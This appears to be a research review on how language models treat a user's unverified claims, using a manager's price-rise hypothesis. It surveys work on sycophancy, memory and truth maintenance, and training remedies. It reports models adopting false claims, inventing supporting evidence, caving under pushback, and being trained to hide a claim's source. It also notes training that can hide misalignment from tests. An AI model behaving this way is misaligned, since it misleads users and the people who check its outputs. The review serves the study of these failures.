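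Lin and colleagues ran 7,160 trials on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short writing, planning and coding tasks. Putting the ambiguous request before the clarification, rather than after it, lowered the success rate from 50.0% to 42.8% for Pro and from 55.4% to 45.7% for Flash, although the models had equivalent information by the end. Pro followed the user's explicit constraints equally often in both orders (about 74%), so the drop seems to come from things the user never stated as constraints. The researchers acknowledge that the order of information can matter for other reasons, such as a model's tendency to give recent text more weight.

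| Task | Success | Contamination score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 |

Contamination was about twice as high in coding tasks as in writing tasks. A writer can often fix a wrong assumption by changing a few sentences, but a program may have the assumption in its data format and in every function that uses it. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction more often (93.5%) than they acted on it (86.4%), so a model saying "You're right, it wasn't the price" is weak evidence that it has changed the ranking script.

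### Summaries, rollback and asking first

Lin and colleagues then compared several ways of carrying a conversation forward.

| What the model worked from | Success | Contamination score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full conversation | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| The full conversation, with written reasoning | 44.3% | 0.182 |
| A summary | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| A record of the single current interpretation | 44.6% | 0.295 |

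Summaries improved success but left more traces of the old assumption. The researchers found that 62.5% of the summaries had turned an open question into an apparently settled one. The written record did even worse on contamination, probably because it had room for only one interpretation. But asking the model to list several hypotheses produced a far higher contamination score, 1.029. That method did not remove a hypothesis once the user had ruled it out, so a list of alternatives like those intelligence analysts write needs someone to remove the ones that have been ruled out.

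The researchers also tried explicit rollback. After the clarification, they told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild its answer from the corrected request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. Another experiment compared four policies for handling an ambiguous request.

| Policy | Committed to a wrong reading | Contamination score |
| --- | --- | --- |
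| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Two-phase: settle the open questions, then write afresh | 0% | 0.00 |

Of these, listing assumptions is the closest to a status mark, and it removed only about a third of the contamination. But these supplementary experiments were small, with about 200 trials in all, and Lin and colleagues present them as checks on their explanation rather than as a general solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged all the answers, including its own.

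### From what the user wants to what is true

The Meta study concerns assumptions about what the user wants, whereas the manager's hypothesis is about the world. This makes the study's most successful policy, asking first, hard to copy. A user can settle which kind of review the memo is for in one sentence. But if a model asks the manager "Did price really drive them away?", the manager will probably say yes, which adds no evidence. The manager may also need a list of customers this afternoon, before anyone has evidence about the cause.

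Corrections also vary in strength. A clarification about the memo rules out the board meeting completely, but evidence about customers may only make the price explanation less likely. The model should then downgrade the claim but keep considering it, which the contamination score would not reward.

The results for summaries apply better to the manager's hypothesis, because a summariser that turns "this could be either" into "this is a board meeting" can just as easily turn "price may be the cause" into "price was the cause". The rollback results should apply too. Once the fixed-contract comparison refutes the price explanation, the manager needs a new plan, and a model that only edits the old one may keep the six-month discount and give a new reason for it. But no experiment in the study followed a claim that stayed unverified throughout, as the manager's hypothesis usually does.

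### False claims that stay in the conversation

Giovanny and colleagues came closer to that by following claims about the world through 15-turn conversations. After four truthful turns, they introduced a false claim, such as 1 + 1 = 1, and counted how many of the next 11 replies affirmed or built on it. They used ten claims and varied how they introduced each one.

| How the false claim arrived | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
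| --- | --- | --- |
| As the model's own earlier answer | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| As a chain of reasoning | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| As a journal paper the user cited | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| As a document the system had apparently retrieved | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| As an instruction to treat it as true | 94.0% | 84.2% |

A third model, GPT-5.4 Mini, never adopted a false claim in 500 conversations. The scoring distinguished supposing a claim from endorsing it, so a reply that began "If we accept that 1 + 1 = 1, then..." counted as adoption only if the model endorsed the claim. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 11 replies that explored a false claim under an explicit condition like this one.

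The last row is harder to interpret because telling a model to treat a claim as true is close to asking it to suppose the claim, so a model that complies hasn't necessarily been fooled. But in 91% of Gemini's replies and 73% of GLM's in that condition, the model also invented support for the claim, such as new mathematical axioms or historical treaties. Supposing a claim doesn't require inventing evidence for it, and someone who later read about one of those treaties would have no warning that it was made up.

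The two weaker models usually adopted a claim at once or not at all, so the experiment shows little sign of a gradual slide, but it does show instability. GLM returned to the truth at least once in 94.5% of the conversations where it had adopted the claim, and Gemini in 73.9%, but more than four-fifths of those recoveries ended in a relapse. A single correct reply late in a conversation therefore doesn't show that the correction will last.

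In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) repeatedly pressed models to abandon facts they should hold very firmly, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round. In each 20-turn conversation, a user tried a series of persuasive moves without offering any evidence against the fact. The study covered eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. The older models typically gave way within three to eight turns, sometimes after the user merely appealed to friendship. Some newer models resisted such appeals but gave way to philosophical argument. They first conceded that their confidence was only a product of their training data, then treated that concession as a reason to doubt the fact.

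These results may sound worse than they are. Sokol and colleagues recorded a failure at any turn where at least one of five runs gave way, and they counted suspending judgement as giving way. They also didn't test people. But the pattern of concessions is relevant to the manager, who can accidentally do something similar by writing "As we've established, it was price". The model has also learned that the Earth is round and can return to that fact, but it has no comparable fact about the lost customers.

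### What memory programs keep

Some assistants use programs such as mem0 and LangMem to extract apparent facts from a conversation and store them for later ones. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how these programs store a tentative remark. When a user mentioned that Alice had been promoted, mem0 recorded that her clearance was "admin". Both programs turned the remark into a confident statement of fact in every trial, while a store that kept the original words never did.

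Kwon then had five models decide whether to grant requests from Alice, who had permission only to view files. When the memory stated flatly that her clearance was admin, all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests. The rate fell to between 0 and 40% when the memory said she was "probably" an admin, and to 1% or less when it described the claim as "recorded but never verified". For most of the models, the decision depended on how confident the claim sounded and little on who had made it.

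Adding a warning afterwards worked less well. A separate label saying that the value was recorded earlier and "not reconciled" made no difference to two of the five models. An instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but only because the models then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was right. Models distinguished good memories from bad when they could also check a reliable staff directory. The manager's equivalent of that directory is the company's own records, which is another reason to suggest a test along with the list.

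The programs updated their memory when someone corrected the claim in the same conversation. If the correction came elsewhere, the old claim stayed in memory. A manager who learns in a meeting that price wasn't the cause, and never tells the assistant, will probably find the price explanation still in its memory next month.

The form of the mark affects whether it survives. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the doubt either in brackets after the claim or in a labelled field, and had models compress them severely. The manager's hypothesis would look like this in labelled form:

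```
CLAIM: the March price rise drove customers away
SOURCE: the manager
CERTAINTY: unverified
AS_OF: first message
```

Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help. Labels are an easy improvement, but Haiku still lost the doubt more than two-thirds of the time, often along with the claim itself. The models had to compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words, so an ordinary summary should lose less.

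### Keeping the record outside the model

If a model can't reliably keep track of which claims are unverified, another program can. Computer scientists developed such programs, called truth maintenance systems, decades ago. In Jon Doyle's 1979 version, the program stores each belief with its justification, meaning the other beliefs it rests on. When a justification no longer holds, the program withdraws every belief that depended on it.

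Johan de Kleer's 1986 truth maintenance system labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. It can therefore keep rival explanations without choosing between them, which suits unconfirmed hypotheses.

| Recommendation | Assumptions it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Offer the old rate | {price was the cause} |
| Apologise and guarantee delivery dates | {late deliveries were the cause} |
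| Ask former customers why they left | { } |

The labels show which hypotheses each statement depends on, as scope lines do in a written proof. The last recommendation has an empty label because it depends on none of them, so it is safe whatever the cause.

Several projects have applied these ideas to the memory of language models. *PACMI* (2026) points out that withdrawing a claim shouldn't mean deleting it, because someone may later ask what the company used to think. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends storing the source and the reason behind each claim, since a changed premise can affect plans in other projects. The older systems received their justifications in a formal language, but people don't talk in one. *PACMI* relies on human annotators to supply the links between claims, while *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) has a model extract them from the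 dialogue.

### Eight operations and a dependency map

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete system of this kind. A language model called the Interpreter reads each utterance and labels it with one or more of eight operations.

| Operation | What it does | Example from the manager's conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | Records a reported fact | "Cancellations jumped in April." |
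| Hypothesize | Proposes an explanation | "Perhaps the price rise drove them away." |
| Support | Adds evidence for a claim | "Many of them complained about the cost." |
| Undermine | Adds evidence against a claim | "Fixed-contract customers left just as often." |
| Revise | Retracts or contradicts a claim | "So it wasn't the price." |
| Expand awareness | Introduces a new possibility | "A rival launched that month too." |
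| Resolve | Settles a claim or a decision | "The exit survey confirms it." |
| Question | Opens an issue | "Why did they leave?" |

An ordinary program then updates a dependency map. Each claim has a record in the map, with links to the records it depends on and a status label: active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. Evidence against an active claim changes its label to weakened, and a retraction changes it to abandoned. The program also writes a short account of any changes into the conversation, where the model can read it.

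To check a proposed reply, the program finds the record for the reply's claim and follows the links to everything the claim depends on, directly or indirectly. The reply passes, or is "grounded", only if every record along the way is active or resolved. To find what a retraction affects, the program follows the links in reverse. Neither step needs a language model, and a retraction query takes less than a millionth of a second even after 2,000 turns.

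He et al. compared how five models performed with the map and with retrieval, which searches the earlier text for relevant passages. In one test, the premises of a logic problem change seven times, and the model must judge a conclusion after each change. GPT-4o answered all seven correctly in 16.1% of cases unaided, 24.2% with retrieval and 34.8% with the map. In another test, the model receives a long list of facts in which later entries replace more than a third of the facts. On questions that required linking several facts, the models scored 4 to 13% with retrieval and 64 to 74% with the map.

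The gains were smaller in long, open-ended conversations. When the conversation had revised something the answer depended on, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval. When nothing relevant had changed, there was no reliable difference between the two. The map helped with the problem it was designed for, but its average score was still low.

### Withdrawing the price explanation

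Here is how a map of this kind could record part of the manager's conversation.

| No. | Record | Kind | Rests on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Many customers left in April | Observation | |
| 2 | Bills rose in March, except on fixed contracts | Observation | |
| 3 | The yearly value of each lost account | Observation | |
| 4 | The price rise drove them away | Hypothesis | 1, 2 |
| 5 | Start with long-standing customers whose bills rose most | Recommendation | 2, 4 |
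| 6 | Offer the old rate for six months | Recommendation | 4 |
| 7 | Set aside £20,000 for the campaign | Recommendation | 6 |
| 8 | Whatever the offer, call the largest accounts first | Recommendation | 3 |
| 9 | Ask a sample of former customers why they left | Recommendation | 1 |

The manager now reports that customers on fixed contracts left just as often as the rest. The program enters this as a new observation that counts against record 4, which becomes weakened. When the manager adds "So it wasn't the price", record 4 becomes abandoned, and the program looks for everything that rests on it:

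```
Rests directly on 4:   5, 6
Rests on 5 or 6:       7
Rests on 7:            nothing
Affected:              5, 6, 7
```

The choice of customers, the discount and the budget are no longer justified. The three observations still hold, as does the advice to call the largest accounts first and ask former customers why they left. A program that checked only one step back would have missed the budget, and the company might have set aside £20,000 for a discount it no longer planned to offer.

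In this system, "falls" means that someone should review the recommendation. The query reports records 5 to 7 but doesn't rewrite the plan. The Meta results suggest the model should then build a new plan instead of editing the old one. The system can also be too strict. If the model had a second reason to start with long-standing customers, such as their higher spending, the program would add it to the list for record 5 and still reject the record when price fell, because everything on the list has to stand. Doyle's design avoids this by letting a belief have several separate justifications, any one of which is enough.

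A more serious gap is that the check catches replies that rest on abandoned claims but not replies that present an open hypothesis as fact. Hypotheses and observations both start as active, so "Price drove them away" would pass the check on the day the manager first guessed it. A developer could require replies to mark any conclusion that rests on an unconfirmed explanation. Records 5, 6 and 7 would then need "if price was the cause", but records 8 and 9 would not. The system would also need a separate category for recommendations, which it currently enters as hypotheses.

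### A model still has to label each utterance

Finding what a retraction affects is fairly easy once the correct links are in place. He and colleagues tested this on 64 scenarios from investigation files, and their program found exactly the right set every time. GPT-4o, asked directly, got all 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain of reasoning and 61 when it saw the whole file. Turning ordinary talk into correct records and links is harder, and the system leaves that to a language model.

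In the manager's first message, "Customers left because of the March price rise" is a hypothesis phrased as a report. The system's definition of "observe" requires a sincere assertion, and the manager is sincere. If the Interpreter chooses that label, the guess enters the map as an unsupported fact, and the proposed rule about unconfirmed explanations would never apply to it. "As we've established, it was price" could lead the Interpreter to choose "resolve", which is just as bad. If the manager instead asks about "the customers we lost to the March price rise", the Interpreter has to detect the presupposition before it can label it.

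The researchers wrote a 13-turn conversation about a computer failure and had models label each turn. With full definitions, Claude Sonnet 4 gave exactly the right set of labels for 54% of turns, and for 63% when it could also see the current state of the map. Qwen2.5 7B scored 26% and 29%. Many errors were partial, such as missing one of two labels. But on the four turns where a claim's status changed or a new possibility appeared, no model was exactly right more than half the time.

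GPT-4o did far better on the logic problems, where it recorded 4,355 of the 4,361 removals that mattered, but those texts state each change explicitly. All these models are now old, and newer ones may label conversations more accurately. They would need to be very accurate, because mistakes persist in the map. If a model labels each utterance correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 13% chance of labeling 40 utterances without a mistake (0.95⁴⁰).

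Labelling a hypothesis as a fact is the more serious mistake, because it can lead the company to waste a campaign, while the opposite mistake only adds an unnecessary "if". A system could therefore ask the manager to confirm before it starts treating a hypothesis as a fact: "Has anyone checked that it was price, or are we still assuming it?" The manager can answer in a few words, and developers could add the question without training the model to keep the label by itself. But the Interpreter would still have to recognise that the manager had made a claim worth asking about.

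## Can training produce the behaviour?

A separate record of unverified claims is reliable only if the model fills it in accurately, so developers have a reason to train the behaviour into the model itself. They already do a lot of training that affects it, mostly for other purposes, and some of that training makes models more likely to adopt a user's claim.

### What raters reward

Preference training usually uses a reward model, a program trained on people's comparisons of replies to score new ones. If people favour replies that agree with them, the reward model will probably give such replies higher scores.

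*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) examined whether human raters prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, using 15,000 pairs of replies from one of Anthropic's datasets. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of that choice. When people chose between a correction and a well-written sycophantic reply, they tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably.

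They also tested five assistants from that period, including Claude 2 and GPT-4. In one test, which resembles the manager's message, a user asks for an analysis of a poem but names the wrong author, such as Sylvia Plath for a poem by John Donne. The assistants could all identify the real poet when asked, but they often analysed the poem as Plath's without comment.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when such preferences make a model more sycophantic. Preference training usually aims for a high reward without moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the result is

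new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is how hard the training pushes. Say that a model adopts the manager's explanation in 40% of its replies and marks it as unverified in the other 60%. If adopting replies earn 1 point, marked replies earn 0 and β is 1, the share that adopt the explanation rises to 0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6), or 64%. If the marked replies earn the point instead, it falls to 20%. The method itself is neutral, and the direction depends on which replies the reward favours.

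The effect of the reward also depends on how often the model adopted the explanation before training. With the same reward, a model that started at only 1% would rise to less than 3%. Preference training therefore has the most influence when the model starts out about equally likely to adopt the explanation or not. That may well be the case for claims like the manager's, since the model has no knowledge of its own that would favour either response.

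A reward model can favour correction on average even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. If an agreeing reply wins 60% of the time against each of nine ordinary corrections and 1% of the time against a tenth, excellent one, it wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the standard reward model works in log-odds, which average (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. A few excellent examples of a marked reply could therefore have a large effect on the average reward.

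Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user who suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply became more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

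They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, because a rater who shares the mistake will prefer a reply that repeats it. A thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it was too agreeable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia cite OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals.

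As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing training's other effects as little as possible. In the 40% example, the penalty would be 1 point. They did not train a model this way, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

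For the manager's message, the penalty would have to apply to unverified claims as well as false ones, and it would need a detector that can tell endorsing a claim from supposing it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia warn that even neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement, and that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. A crude detector would penalise the reply that supposes the claim just for using it. Even with a good detector, the penalty would only train the model to mark the claim's status, because it gives no credit for a useful list of customers.

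### What each stage of training adds

People often blame preference training for sycophancy in general. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* by measuring sycophancy in 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from five families of open models. Each family included a base model, trained only to predict text, and at least one version trained further as an assistant.

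To separate how far a claim moves a model from how sure the model was beforehand, the researchers measured the model's lead, meaning the log-odds of its own answer against the suggested one, and how much the claim reduced it. If "I think the answer is B" reduces two models' leads by 2, a model that started with a lead of 1 changes its answer, while one that started with a lead of 5 keeps it. Assistant training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, so assistants can look more resistant than base models without giving the user's claim any less weight.

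Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. They gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong, for example. The researchers made ten such comparisons for each of five pairs of base and released models on each of four sets of questions. The direction of the difference was the same in the released model and its base in 196 of the 200 cases.

Even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, had at least half as much effect as a professor's statement that the answer was B. This is a problem for supposing, because a model has to mention a hypothesis to reason from it. If the same effect holds for hypotheses, the mention alone may make the model judge the hypothesis more likely when someone later asks whether it is true.

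Giving way in conversation had a different origin. After a model answered correctly, the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason. The three base models that could do this test mostly kept their answers, and almost never abandoned the fifth they held most firmly. Every assistant version gave way more often than its base. Released models abandoned over half of their loosely held answers and 6% to 52% of their firmest ones.

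Assistants changed their answers even more often when the user's objection named an alternative. They followed the suggestion "I think the answer is B" on 12 to 52% of questions when it came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when it came after their own answer. In most model families, the model's confidence in its original answer made little difference. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would give up a confident answer less readily than an uncertain one.

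These results suggest that many assistants would also withdraw a caveat such as "I can't confirm that price was the cause" if the manager replied "I don't think that's right, it was price". The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the models had to answer with a letter. The main tests also used models with only 7 or 8 billion weights.

Ordinary fine-tuning also made models more likely to give way. Tülu 3 models gave way most after this stage, and preference training then reduced the problem. In OLMo 2 models, the problem grew at every stage. This fits the mathematical result that preference training can either increase or reduce the tendency to give way. Yao and colleagues also found three useful behaviours, each in at least one model: keeping firm answers, discounting unreliable sources, and giving way only when unsure. No model did all three, but the researchers see no reason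 why a training recipe couldn't combine them.

### Teaching a model to ignore the user's opinion

One family of remedies involves training a model on many examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. In 2023, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic examples, each containing a claim with a known answer and a user's opinion that was unrelated to whether the claim was true. They trained the models to give the correct answer whatever the user thought.

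In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models without needing known answers. They recorded the model's reply to an ordinary question, added a sentence to the question in which the user favours a wrong option, and fine-tuned the model to give the same reply as before. In a variant, they trained the model's internal activations on the altered question to match those on the original. They compared both methods with preference training on pairs of better and worse replies, and with fine-tuning on old answers from GPT-3.5.

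The table shows how often two models avoided the user's wrong answer and how accurately they answered the same exam questions when the user gave no opinion.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B avoids wrong answer | Gemma accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash avoids wrong answer | Gemini accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Consistent replies | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
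| Consistent activations | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Preference pairs | 72.5% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-3.5's answers | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |

Consistency training helped Gemma substantially and Gemini a little, with no large loss of accuracy. Training on GPT-3.5's answers seriously damaged Gemini, which was already a much better model than GPT-3.5, so collecting ideal replies from an older model is risky.

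These tests used only wrong suggestions, so they can't show whether the trained models still accepted good ones. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to ignore too much. The concern is serious, given the earlier evidence that making models less sycophantic often makes them less responsive to good sources.

Both remedies train a model to meet part of the third requirement, that a claim's status should change only with evidence. Neither teaches the model to mark a claim, and they could discourage it from reasoning from one. For example, if a developer treated the manager's hypothesis as an irrelevant opinion, consistency training would teach the model to recommend the same customers whatever cause the manager proposed.

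The method might suit the manager's case if the developer trained for consistency only on questions about why the customers left, and let the model use the supposition elsewhere. When the manager asks the model to suppose that price was the cause, its answer to "Why did the customers leave?" should stay the same, but its answer to "Whom should we win back first?" should change. Irpan and colleagues did not try this.

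### Rewarding both resistance and acceptance

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to hold on to right answers and give up wrong ones. They had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several replies under different instructions, such as to argue from logic, appeal to emotion, or accept or resist what the other model had said. Each debate therefore branched into a tree of possible conversations.

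A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus the scores of all the replies that followed from it:

score of a reply = (1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0) + total score of the replies directly below it.

A reply that only said "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to the right answer later. The researchers paired differently scored replies to the same message, and trained larger and smaller models to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair. Examples of resisting were more common, so they removed some to balance the two kinds. For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind of example.

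| Llama 3.1 70B | Keeps a right answer | Corrects a wrong answer | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Trained only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Trained to do both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist challenges nearly destroyed the model's ability to accept corrections. It also didn't help the model keep right answers, apparently because some trained versions stopped answering questions. Training the model both to resist bad challenges and to accept good ones improved both abilities. If every wrong answer counts as an error about when to give way, d′ (how well a model distinguishes good challenges from bad) rose from about 0.4 to about 1.3. The smaller Mistral 7B kept right answers much more often, rising from 25.3% to 53.0%, but accepted corrections somewhat less often,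 falling from 65.6% to 59.2%.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer can train resistance without stubbornness. Ma and colleagues found that rewarding both only reduced the trade-off, so success may depend on the data and the model.

The probabilities that one trained model gave to its original answer and to the alternative were enough to predict its choice between them about 96% of the time. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to adopt whichever answer it considered more probable.

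Plausibility is a good guide in trivia, where a model often recognises an answer it couldn't recall, but a poor one in the manager's case. A price rise is a very plausible reason for customers to leave, so this training might make a model more willing to accept it as the cause. The method trains the third requirement where the model already knows enough to judge. It doesn't reward a model for marking a claim or for reasoning from a claim it doesn't accept.

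### Training a model to state what it represents as false

Replies that suppose something false are an obvious source of training examples, since a developer can check them against the truth, but training on them may be risky. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on harmful data in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in many others. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect from data that is false but otherwise harmless.

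Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one might say it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They then asked the model unrelated questions designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, such as dishonesty or a wish to manipulate people. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. The model mostly kept its general abilities.

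The trained models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still assigned the true answers a higher probability on multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect the misalignment comes from this conflict between what a model states and what it still represents as true.

They examined the idea more closely with 12 facts that the model knew well, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union. For each one, they trained a model to state a false alternative, in this case that Remain had won. They then used a probe to estimate how strongly the model still represented the true fact:

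surviving belief = (average probe score of true statements − average probe score of false ones) ÷ spread of scores on unrelated text.

Every model stated the false version, but they differed in how much of the true belief they retained. Models that retained more of it were more misaligned, with correlations of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Each correlation rests on only 12 facts, and the researchers measured how much of the true belief survived but didn't vary it directly, so the results don't prove that the conflict between the true and false versions causes the misalignment.

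They came closer to testing the cause by teaching the same false facts in two ways. A model wrote the *instructed* examples after a hidden prompt told it to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to acknowledge that this was false. For the *immersive* examples, the hidden prompt described a world in which Remain had won, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

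The immersive examples produced less misalignment for at least 11 of the 12 facts, but most of the models trained on them came to represent the false version as true. Neither result is acceptable for a developer who wants a model to suppose things, because the instructed model outputs a claim it represents as false, while the immersive model no longer represents which version is true.

Screening the data would not have revealed the problem. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any of these false datasets, and GPT-4o, when asked to judge harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

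### What the model sees during training

Before fine-tuning, the researchers deleted the hidden prompts and removed answers that hedged or hinted at the truth. Each training example therefore contained only an ordinary question and a confident false answer, with no sign that the answer was a supposition.

| Training data | What the model sees after a question about Britain and the EU | What this teaches |
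| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed | "Remain won, so Britain is still a member." | To state a claim that it still represents as false |
| Immersive | The same claim, written as part of a consistent world | To state the claim and largely to believe it |
| Marked supposition (not tested) | "If Remain had won, Britain would probably still be a member." | To state a conditional that it can represent as true |

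If the conflict explanation is right, marked suppositions should be much safer, because a model can represent the conditional in the last row as true without contradicting the fact that Leave won. This is only an inference, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues never trained a model with the framing left in. They also excluded facts on which the original model had no clear view, so their results provide little evidence either way about claims of that kind, such as the manager's explanation.

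A developer could recreate the dangerous data by accident. Developers often write a detailed prompt, collect good replies, and then train on the replies without the prompt. If the prompt includes "Suppose the price rise drove them away" and the reply includes "Start with long-standing customers because price drove them away", deleting the prompt leaves the price explanation stated as fact. The safest rule is for each reply to mark which claims are only supposed, so that it can be understood without the prompt.

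Keeping the prompt in the data might also help. Inoculation prompting requests an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows less of it when nobody requests it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues list its effect on false information as an open question. They also cite evidence that it can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the training data. A model trained this way could behave well until a user wrote "suppose", so a developer should repeat the misalignment tests with suppositions in the prompt.

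It is also unclear how well labelling a statement stops a model from absorbing it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes models fine-tuned on statements with two tags, one marking reliable statements and the other unreliable ones. When the models later trained on new statements, they absorbed more from those with the reliable tag. So a model can learn what a label means, and this can affect its later learning, but the difference was small. A "hypothetical" tag might likewise reduce, but not prevent, a model's learning from a false statement.

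### Training a model to hide that a claim is supplied

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to treat any claim in a field labelled "facts" as its own knowledge. This is almost the opposite of holding a hypothesis without endorsing it. Safety researchers could use such a model to study how it behaves when it believes, for example, that nobody is testing it.

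The researchers generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subjects, along with news articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if each fact were true. They then trained Qwen3-8B to follow a stated fact with a matching document. Their main measure was the share of replies that relied on the supplied fact without mentioning its source, even in the model's written reasoning.

Before this training, the share was close to zero in most of the tests. When the model's answer followed a supplied fact, it almost always attributed that fact to the prompt. In effect, the model already marked the claim's status, at least when the claim came in a labelled field.

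Training removed much of that habit, including for facts the model had never seen. On simple questions, the measure rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The trained model also invented authorities to support the false facts and dismissed the true ones as outdated. The researchers then added a stage of training that rewarded a reply only if it acted on the fact without naming the source. This made the model mention the source even less often.

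This is indirect but encouraging evidence that training could produce the opposite behaviour, because it suggests that a model can learn a general way to present supplied claims, not just a response to particular ones. A developer could keep the requirement to use the claim but reverse the other half of the reward, so that a reply scores only if it also says that the claim is an assumption. This might not work as well, since most text states claims without marking them as assumptions, and a model may learn to drop such a mark more easily than to keep it.

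The experiment also shows that a model trained to act on a false fact under one condition can start acting on it when that condition is absent. The researchers tried three learning rates, which set how much each example changes the model. When the fact appeared in its labelled field, all three rates soon produced the same level of apparent belief. At the two higher rates, however, the model also began to act on the fact when the field was missing. In the manager's case, the equivalent fault would be that a model practised supposing that price rises drive customers away, then later presented this as general knowledge to someone who had never mentioned it.

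Rewarding a model for its wording can also change only its wording. Sutradhar and Roger note that their final training stage might have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without changing what it believed. A model rewarded for writing "supposing" could similarly learn to put the word at the top of every reply and then treat the claim as settled.

### A training set for the manager's case

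None of these methods trains a model to meet all three requirements together. A dataset that did this would need to present the same claim in several ways, so that the model has to attend to the claim's status as well as its content. Here is how such a dataset might look for the manager.

| How the claim appears | The manager writes | The right reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supposed | "Suppose the price rise drove them away. Whom should we win back first?" | "If it did, start with long-standing customers whose bills rose most." |
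| Asserted | "The price rise drove them away. Whom should we win back first?" | "I can't confirm that price was the cause. If it was, start with long-standing customers whose bills rose most." |
| Asked about | "Did the price rise drive them away?" | "I don't know. Check whether customers on fixed contracts left as often as the rest." |
| Supported by evidence | "We surveyed nearly everyone who left, and most gave price as their main reason. Whom should we win back first?" | "Your survey points to price, so start with long-standing customers whose bills rose most." |

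Three of the replies recommend the same customers and differ only in how they present the cause. A model can't get them all right by always hedging or by copying the manager's tone. The set would also need versions with a different cause, such as late deliveries, where the list of customers should change but the marks should stay the same.

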